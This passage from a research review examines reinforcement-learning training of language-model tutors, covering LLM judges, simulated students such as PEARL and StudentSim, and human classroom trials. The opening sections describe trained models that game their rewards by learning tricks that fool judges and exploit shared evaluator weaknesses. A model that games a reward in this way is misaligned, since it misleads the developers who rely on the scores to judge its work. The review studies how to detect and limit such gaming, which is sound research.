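This result is more worrying because the reward averaged the evaluators' log-probabilities, which gives one doubtful evaluator great influence. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16. If all four give it 90%, the average is −0.11, which is a much higher reward. One doubtful evaluator could therefore have kept the model from earning a high reward. The model instead found solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed, so their weaknesses must have overlapped.

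Giving the evaluator a few verified answers worked better. Accuracy remained stable when it had the true answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%. The judges in PEARL and EDUARDO always receive the correct answer, so they already have this protection against false mathematics. Hints have no answer key, so the protection doesn't extend to judging their quality. The nearest equivalent would be for teachers to rate a small sample of the newest dialogues throughout training, so that the developer can correct the judge as the tutor changes.

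A judge that takes no part in training can reveal over-optimisation, though it can't prevent it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with Gemma for this reason, and Macina and colleagues trained with Qwen and tested with Gemini. PEARL's tutor passes this check. Training raised its average score by 13.3 points under its own reward model and by 15.1 under Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the tutor had mainly learnt to score well with its training judge, the gain under Gemini should have been smaller. This evidence is weaker because Gemini also supplied the training judge's ratings.

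Gandhi and colleagues found that their model's tricks worked less well when the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge from another family is therefore useful for detecting such tricks. But a developer who runs many versions and keeps the one that this judge scores highest is also optimising against it, though more slowly.

The most common response is to repair the judge's rules, with mixed results. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the tricks and added a reward for suitable length, the model learned other tricks. EDUARDO's judge has rules against the two shortcuts seen in development. The researchers also read conversations and had a separate judge rate how much of the work the student did independently. They did not train a tutor without these rules, so we don't know how much each rule helped. ClinTutor-R1 is better evidence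 that a targeted repair can work, because its safety rating fell sharply without the veto, though a model gave that rating too.

### Acting confused and being confused

A simulated student can make mistakes either because it is a capable model instructed to act confused or because it is a weaker model that finds the problem too hard.

A model playing a student is less realistic when it already has the correct answer, as GPT-5-mini did in *MisconceptDialogue*. Macina and colleagues cite evidence that such simulated students make deliberate errors and learn unnaturally well, so they prefer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which makes real errors.

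Llama's errors are real, but they aren't necessarily like a human student's. It solves a typical problem in about a quarter of its attempts, so it often fails once and then succeeds without any help. If attempts were independent, two of them would include a correct one 44% of the time. A human student who believes that a term keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign will keep writing 3x = 6. The hint "Try once more" can therefore work with Llama without helping that student.

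This simulated student is also unusually cooperative, because its instructions say that it will be tested, that the teacher knows more mathematics and that it is best to collaborate. The tutor never has to deal with a student who is bored or just wants the answer.

PEARL uses a more elaborate simulated student. For each problem, the software lists the knowledge that the solution requires and records which parts the student has mastered. A profile adds five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. The software first selects the student's action, such as attempting a step or asking for help, and then Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a matching reply.

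To test how realistic the simulated student was, the researchers cut off 1,000 real tutoring conversations from Eedi just before the student replied. Human experts then saw the real reply beside a simulated one and had to identify which was real.

| Simulated student | Experts correct | Realism of whole dialogues (1 to 5, rated by Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 61.8% | 4.46 |
| MathDial | 63.3% | 3.88 |
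| SocraticLM | 65.3% | 3.49 |

The experts identified the real student 61.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so they often couldn't tell the difference. If they guessed whenever they were unsure, they recognised the real student in about 24% of cases. The 1.5-point difference between PEARL and MathDial could easily be chance. Gemini's ratings showed a much larger difference, but they were of whole dialogues, and PEARL's evidence doesn't show whether people would agree with them.

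Believable replies may also be of little use for training, because a tutor gets little practice in diagnosis if the simulated student rarely shows a misconception. Gemini labelled the replies of PEARL's student in 500 dialogues, classing 65.7% as correct attempts, 25.3% as partly correct and only 4.5% as incorrect. It found a misconception in 1.7%. The other two simulated students made even fewer incorrect attempts and never showed frustration, whereas PEARL's student showed it in 2.9% of replies.

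The researchers also tested whether the trained tutor depends on its own simulated student:

| Simulated student | Untrained tutor | Trained tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |
| PEARL | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |

This is good evidence that the tutor did not just learn the quirks of one student. However, the judge apparently stayed the same, since the last row matches the scores from PEARL's own reward model. These scores rate the tutor's conduct, not what the student could do afterwards. The trained tutor scores almost the same with all three students, which may mean that it adapts well to each of them or that it has a style this judge rates highly with any student.

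### Training a student on real records

*StudentSim* (September 2026) takes a third approach and trains the simulated student on records of real ones. The simulated student is meant to respond to a problem as a particular student did, mistakes included (fidelity), and to correct a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance (responsiveness).

One student rarely produces enough data to train a model. Half of the English learners in the collection wrote three essays or fewer. The researchers therefore train in two stages, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The first stage uses pooled records from many students, such as 100,000 from 100 chess players, to teach the model common mistakes and how guidance relates to corrections. The second stage continues training on one student's records: about 1,000 for a chess player, 153 for a mathematics student and 73 for an English learner. In both stages,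 a fifth of the training examples include guidance.

They tested 60 such simulators, of 30 chess players, 15 English learners and 15 mathematics students, on records held out of training. For comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 each student's history in a prompt and had it simulate the student. In chess, the "simple baseline" is Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating but can't take guidance as input. In the other subjects, it is the untrained Qwen model. All scores run from 0 to 1.

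| Measure | Subject | Simple baseline | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Chess | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| | English | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| | Mathematics | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Responsiveness | Chess | 0.272 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| | English | 0.020 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| | Mathematics | 0.613 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

Fidelity in chess is the share of positions in which the simulator chose the player's actual move. In one position where three players made three different moves, StudentSim predicted all three, Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone, and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. Over 5,000 positions per player, GPT-5.4 matched the real move less than half as often as StudentSim, which is strong evidence against having a general model act as a particular chess player. In mathematics, where the simulator predicted which of four options a student chose, the difference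 between the two was under 3 points on about 990 answers and may be due to chance.

Responsiveness is a limited measure of realism because it records whether the simulator reached the correct answer after guidance, not whether it did what the real student did next. A simulator could get a perfect score by understanding every hint, which few real students do. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance for mistakes in old records, so the students in those records never read it. In one example, a player pushed a pawn and missed a strong queen check, and the guidance was to compare his move with "a forcing queen move that gives check from the queenside". StudentSim finds the check and GPT-5.4 moves the queen to the wrong square, but nobody knows what the player would have done with the guidance.

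The researchers chose this measure because, they argue, a tutor can't learn which guidance is better from a student who ignores it. A tutor also can't learn this from a student who succeeds after any guidance. If a simulator corrected 91% of its mistakes after good guidance and 85% after vague guidance, the tutor would gain only 0.06 from the better version. EDUARDO's student had a similar weakness, since its gains hardly differed between telling and asking. A developer should therefore also measure how often the simulator recovers after irrelevant or misleading guidance, and compare that with how often it recovers after good guidance.

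### A chess tutor trained on a simulated student

The researchers trained a chess tutor to test whether a better simulated student produces a better tutor. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images of the board as well as text. The tutor's reward depends on how much the simulated student's move improves, as measured by the chess engine Stockfish, after the student reads the tutor's explanation. They compared three tutors with the same supervised starting point: one without reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student and one trained with StudentSim.

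Eight competitive players gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor had written each explanation. Accuracy is the share of explanations without a misleading factual error. The other two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the players rated personalisation for a student who prefers to learn through questions.

| Tutor's training | Accuracy | Guidance | Personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
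| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on every measure. In accuracy, it wrote 67 acceptable explanations out of 74, compared with 53 for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 tutor and the tutor without reinforcement learning differed by only three explanations.

However, the StudentSim reward also included two checks that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. Two small models read StudentSim's internal representation of the explanation and checked whether the tutor described the board correctly and whether it followed the intended teaching style. The software multiplied both results by the reward for improving the student's next move. These checks directly encourage accuracy and personalisation, the two measures that improved most. Guidance, which depends most on what the student did with the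 explanation, improved by only 0.23 points over the tutor trained with GPT-5.4.

The researchers credit the simulator with all three improvements because the checks work only by reading its internal representation, and GPT-5.4 does not expose its own. But a developer could add a different check to the GPT-5.4 reward, such as an ordinary program that compares the squares and pieces in an explanation with the position. Comparing a tutor trained on that reward with one trained on StudentSim's moves alone would show how much the simulated student itself contributes.

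The tutor trained with the pooled simulator from the first stage, not with the simulators of individual players. How closely those individual simulators matched their players therefore doesn't explain the tutor's success, and the experiment doesn't show whether imitating one person closely makes a tutor better for that person. The ratings measure what strong players think of the explanations, not whether weaker players play better after reading them.

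## What studies with human learners show

Strong players rated the explanations given by StudentSim's chess tutor, but they didn't have to learn chess from them. Several school experiments have tested whether people learn more from tutors that withhold answers, ask questions and give hints. Most of these tutors were prompted to behave this way rather than trained with rewards, so the experiments test the behaviour that the rewards favour, not the rewards themselves.

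### Practising with a chatbot, then working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. In each session, students first practised mathematics problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. A second group had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. The control group had no AI.

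PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the scores relative to the control group. The last two columns treat the three conditions as a GRPO group, with the control group's score set to 1 and GPT Tutor's exam score also counted as 1.

| Condition | Practice score | Exam score | Advantage if practice is the reward | Advantage if the exam is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
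| No AI | | | −1.11 | +0.71 |
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% | −0.20 | −1.41 |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | No significant difference | +1.31 | +0.71 |

A reward for correct practice answers would rank GPT Base above no AI, although its students did worse in the exam than those who practised alone. It would rank GPT Tutor far above no AI, although its students did no better in the exam. The reward would rank the two chatbots correctly, but it can't distinguish help that improves learning from help that only improves the practice score. The solve rate in TutorRL has the same limitation, because the student model still has the conversation in its context.

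Bastani and colleagues think that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice, much as the simulated student copies x = 4 from the tutor's message. But the human students also missed practice they could have learned from, whereas copying leaves the simulated student no worse at the next problem because practice would not have changed it.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both the teachers' input and the rule against giving answers, so the experiment can't show which of them prevented the harm. Separating their effects would take two more groups: one with a chatbot that has the teachers' input but may give answers, and one with a chatbot that withholds answers without that input.

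It is also unclear why GPT Tutor did not improve exam scores. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them the answers. That fits poorly with their practice scores, which were more than twice those of the control group. Or the hints may have taken away decisions that students should have made themselves, as "What is 9 + 3?" does.

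### A supervised tutor in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive fixed hints after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the software chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. When it chose LearnLM, a human tutor read every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, both tutored students themselves and reviewed LearnLM's drafts.

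After the help, students tried the same multiple-choice question again. If they failed, they had two attempts at another question on the topic. The researchers also looked at the first question of the next unit, for students who reached it on the same day. The percentages are estimates that adjust for students' earlier performance:

| Help after the mistake | Same question, second attempt | Any later question in the unit | First question on the next topic (95% interval) |
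|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic after sessions with LearnLM than after sessions with human tutors, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. That figure may be too high, because the 704 sessions compared came from at most 74 students, and several sessions with one student carry less information than the same number with different students. The paper describes an adjustment for each student's earlier performance, but not for repeated sessions with the same student.

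LearnLM's lead over the fixed hints shrinks from 28 points on the tutored question to 10 on the next topic. A reward based on the second attempt would overstate LearnLM's benefit for later work almost threefold. The comparison may also be biased, because students could cancel a tutoring session before the first message arrived, and the researchers then counted the session as a hint. If impatient students cancelled more often, they would have lowered the results for hints.

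The trial tested LearnLM with human tutors who could correct its drafts. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. Of their edits, 44.3% concerned the pace of the conversation, typically to let a student move on after finding the answer. In one case, LearnLM asked a student who had chosen the right option to explain it in their own words, and the human tutor replaced the question with a short explanation of the last step. PEARL's metacognition rating rewards tutors for getting students to explain their reasoning, so it would probably have scored LearnLM's draft higher. The trial can't show which version was better, because the edits weren't assigned at random, but all five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM's persistence could exasperate students.

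LearnLM also had less to diagnose than the tutors in most training experiments. Each wrong option on Eedi corresponds to a known misconception, and the software gave LearnLM the one that the student's answer indicated. The results are therefore evidence that LearnLM can use a diagnosis under supervision, but not that it can make one. They also suggest that a tutor can withhold answers without leaving human students stuck, even though LearnLM 2.0 Flash had almost never disclosed the answer in simulation and had barely raised the simulated student's solve rate.

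### Small effects and students who don't ask

Other trials support using guiding questions, though less directly. Wang and colleagues gave human tutors suggestions from a language model during lessons. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report that this made students 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. According to *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tutors with the suggestions were more likely to ask guiding questions and less likely to give away answers. But Wang and colleagues randomised access to the suggestions rather than the use of guiding questions, so something else in the suggestions may have helped.

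Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared ChatGPT's hints, human tutors' hints and no hints among 274 participants. Only ChatGPT's hints produced a significant gain over no hints, but the difference between the two kinds of hints was not significant. Adak and colleagues mention that a conversational tutor, Ruffle&Riley, held students' attention better than reading did but gave no significant short-term advantage in learning.

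*Making AI Tutoring Productive* used a stronger comparison. Middle-school students in Tennessee practised for one class period in March 2026 on a platform called NUMI, which had videos, exercises and worked solutions. Some students, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor designed not to give direct answers. Some, also chosen at random, had to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

With this rule, students who had the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of exercise they had practised, but the difference was only marginally significant. The tutor made essentially no difference on the corresponding question for a topic they had not practised, so there is no sign that the benefit spread. The paper presents the 3-point gain as the clearest of several results, and a result selected in this way is likely to overstate the true effect. The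 registry entry (Liut, Oreopoulos and Sangu, 2026, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*) is dated 14 April, after the practice sessions, so it does not establish that the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance.

NUMI's other results show why the choice of proxy matters. In the first exercise, the rule made students attempt 4.62 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but the rule alone produced no clear gain a week later. It would still have scored very highly under a reward for reaching three in a row. With the AI tutor, students were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but took longer to reach a correct answer. A penalty for long dialogues would lower the tutor's score for that extra time, regardless of how students used it.

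The largest of these trials lasted much longer. Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software.

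Grades assigned to use Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, a small effect. Estimates from elsewhere suggest that practising on Khan Academy without AI has about the same effect. That comparison was not randomized, so Khanmigo may still have contributed, but the achievement data can be explained without it.

One likely reason is that students rarely used the tutor. Although 96% wrote to it at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

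The training methods in earlier sections barely prepare a tutor for students who don't start a conversation or don't reply. EDUARDO's simulated student, for example, always does both. A reward that scores finished dialogues also leaves out students who never start one. If a tutor's questions put off half of its students and help the other half, the average over its dialogues will look good. To include the students who stay away, a developer would have to average the result over everyone who had access to the tutor, as these trials do.

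### Reinforcement learning tested on people

No published trial appears to have tested people after they learnt from a language-model tutor trained on a reward with several components. Adak and colleagues, whose search ended on 31 August 2026, include no such trial in their discussion of human learning studies. Of the 88 studies they coded, 10 measured what people learnt, and one measured transfer or delayed retention. The teachers' comparisons of PEARL and the medical students' ratings of ClinTutor-R1 did not measure learning.

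The closest trial used reinforcement learning to choose the next exercise. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching Python to students in ten Taipei high schools for five months in 2025. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half of them received exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise from four levels.

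The algorithm keeps many guesses about a student's starting level, speed of learning and highest attainable level. After each exercise, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit what the student did. A language model supplies part of this evidence by estimating how many serious attempts the student made and how productive the chat was. For example, "Please tell me the answer" counts differently from a question about what a variable represents. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of exercises and assigns the first exercise from the one with the best predicted performance. When the student finishes that exercise, the algorithm updates its guesses and plans again.

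The students with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). An effect of this size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate it to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but the conversion depends on how much students usually learn in a year, which varies greatly between school systems and subjects. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with earlier experience gained 0.008.

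The two halves completed almost the same number of exercises, but the students with adaptive exercises spent more time on them and made more attempts. A language model also gave their conversations with the chatbot better ratings, although both halves used the same chatbot. How people use a tutor may therefore depend on whether the exercise suits them, and a reward for the tutor's messages can't change the exercise. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the exam result, because the researchers did not assign effort at random.

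Even in this study, the algorithm maximised the performance predicted by its own model of the student, which the researchers had calibrated in a pilot study. They used the exam only to test the result. The physics tutor of Chi and colleagues, described earlier, learned from the scores of real students, but it only had to choose between telling students a step and eliciting it from them. Its large effect was measured against a version trained to produce low learning gains.

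Chung and colleagues find that most earlier experiments on choosing exercises either changed several things at once or used a weak baseline. They also cite a 2019 review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, which found that adaptive systems often help less experienced learners most. Their own result for beginners resembles this pattern. A fixed sequence already suits some students, so an algorithm can improve on it only where it doesn't suit the others.

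### The cost of a reward from real learners

The first obstacle to training a tutor directly on people's test scores is the number of scores needed. EDUARDO needs 256 dialogues for each of its roughly 100 updates. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 students, who took one final exam each. At one score per dialogue, that study's five months of teaching in ten schools would provide enough scores for three updates.

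Each of those scores also reflects about 150 choices of exercise, because the course had ten modules with about 15 exercises each, and far more chatbot messages. Testing students sooner gives more scores, with fewer decisions behind each. On Eedi, for example, 704 of the 971 tutoring sessions had a result on the next topic. But a test on the same day can't detect forgetting.

Scores from real learners are noisy too. Suppose LearnLM's true lead over human tutors on the next topic is 5.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual significance level, a trial would need next-topic results from about 1,200 sessions with each kind of tutor, even if the sessions were all independent. The British trial had such results from only 704 sessions in total. At the same pace, the larger trial would take about 24 weeks, and it would compare only two tutors. Reinforcement learning has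 to compare many slightly different versions of one tutor.

GRPO compares eight dialogues that begin with the same problem and the same simulated student, so the differences in reward come from the dialogues and from chance. A real student who has understood why adding 3 undoes a −3 can't go back and learn it from a different hint, so the software would have to compare eight different students. If half of them had a 30% chance of passing the test and the other half an 80% chance, while a better hint added 5 percentage points, the advantages would mostly reflect which student was in each dialogue. A pre-test can correct for some of the difference between students, but it takes up lesson time and is itself noisy.

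Training also requires the tutor to try things that may not work. Bad dialogues don't harm simulated students, but GPT Base left real students with lower exam scores. Human supervision, as in the British trial, limits this risk, but a teacher then has to read every message. The score also partly reflects the teacher's corrections, so it measures the tutor's own performance less accurately.

Earlier systems made learning from people practical by giving the algorithm few options, such as telling or eliciting, or four levels of difficulty. A language model, by contrast, can write almost any sentence. One compromise is to use real learners' scores to train only the choice of strategy, for example among AdaTutor's six, and leave the wording to a model trained in simulation. Each score would then provide much more information about the tutor's choice, because there would be six options instead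 of countless possible messages.

Developers can also use existing human results to check a simulated student before using it to train a tutor. They could let it practise with an unrestricted chatbot, with a tutor that gives hints, and alone, then test it without help. To match the Turkish experiment, it should do worst after using the unrestricted chatbot and about equally well after the other two. If it does as well after receiving answers as after practising alone, a reward based on its test scores will not discourage the tutor from giving away answers.
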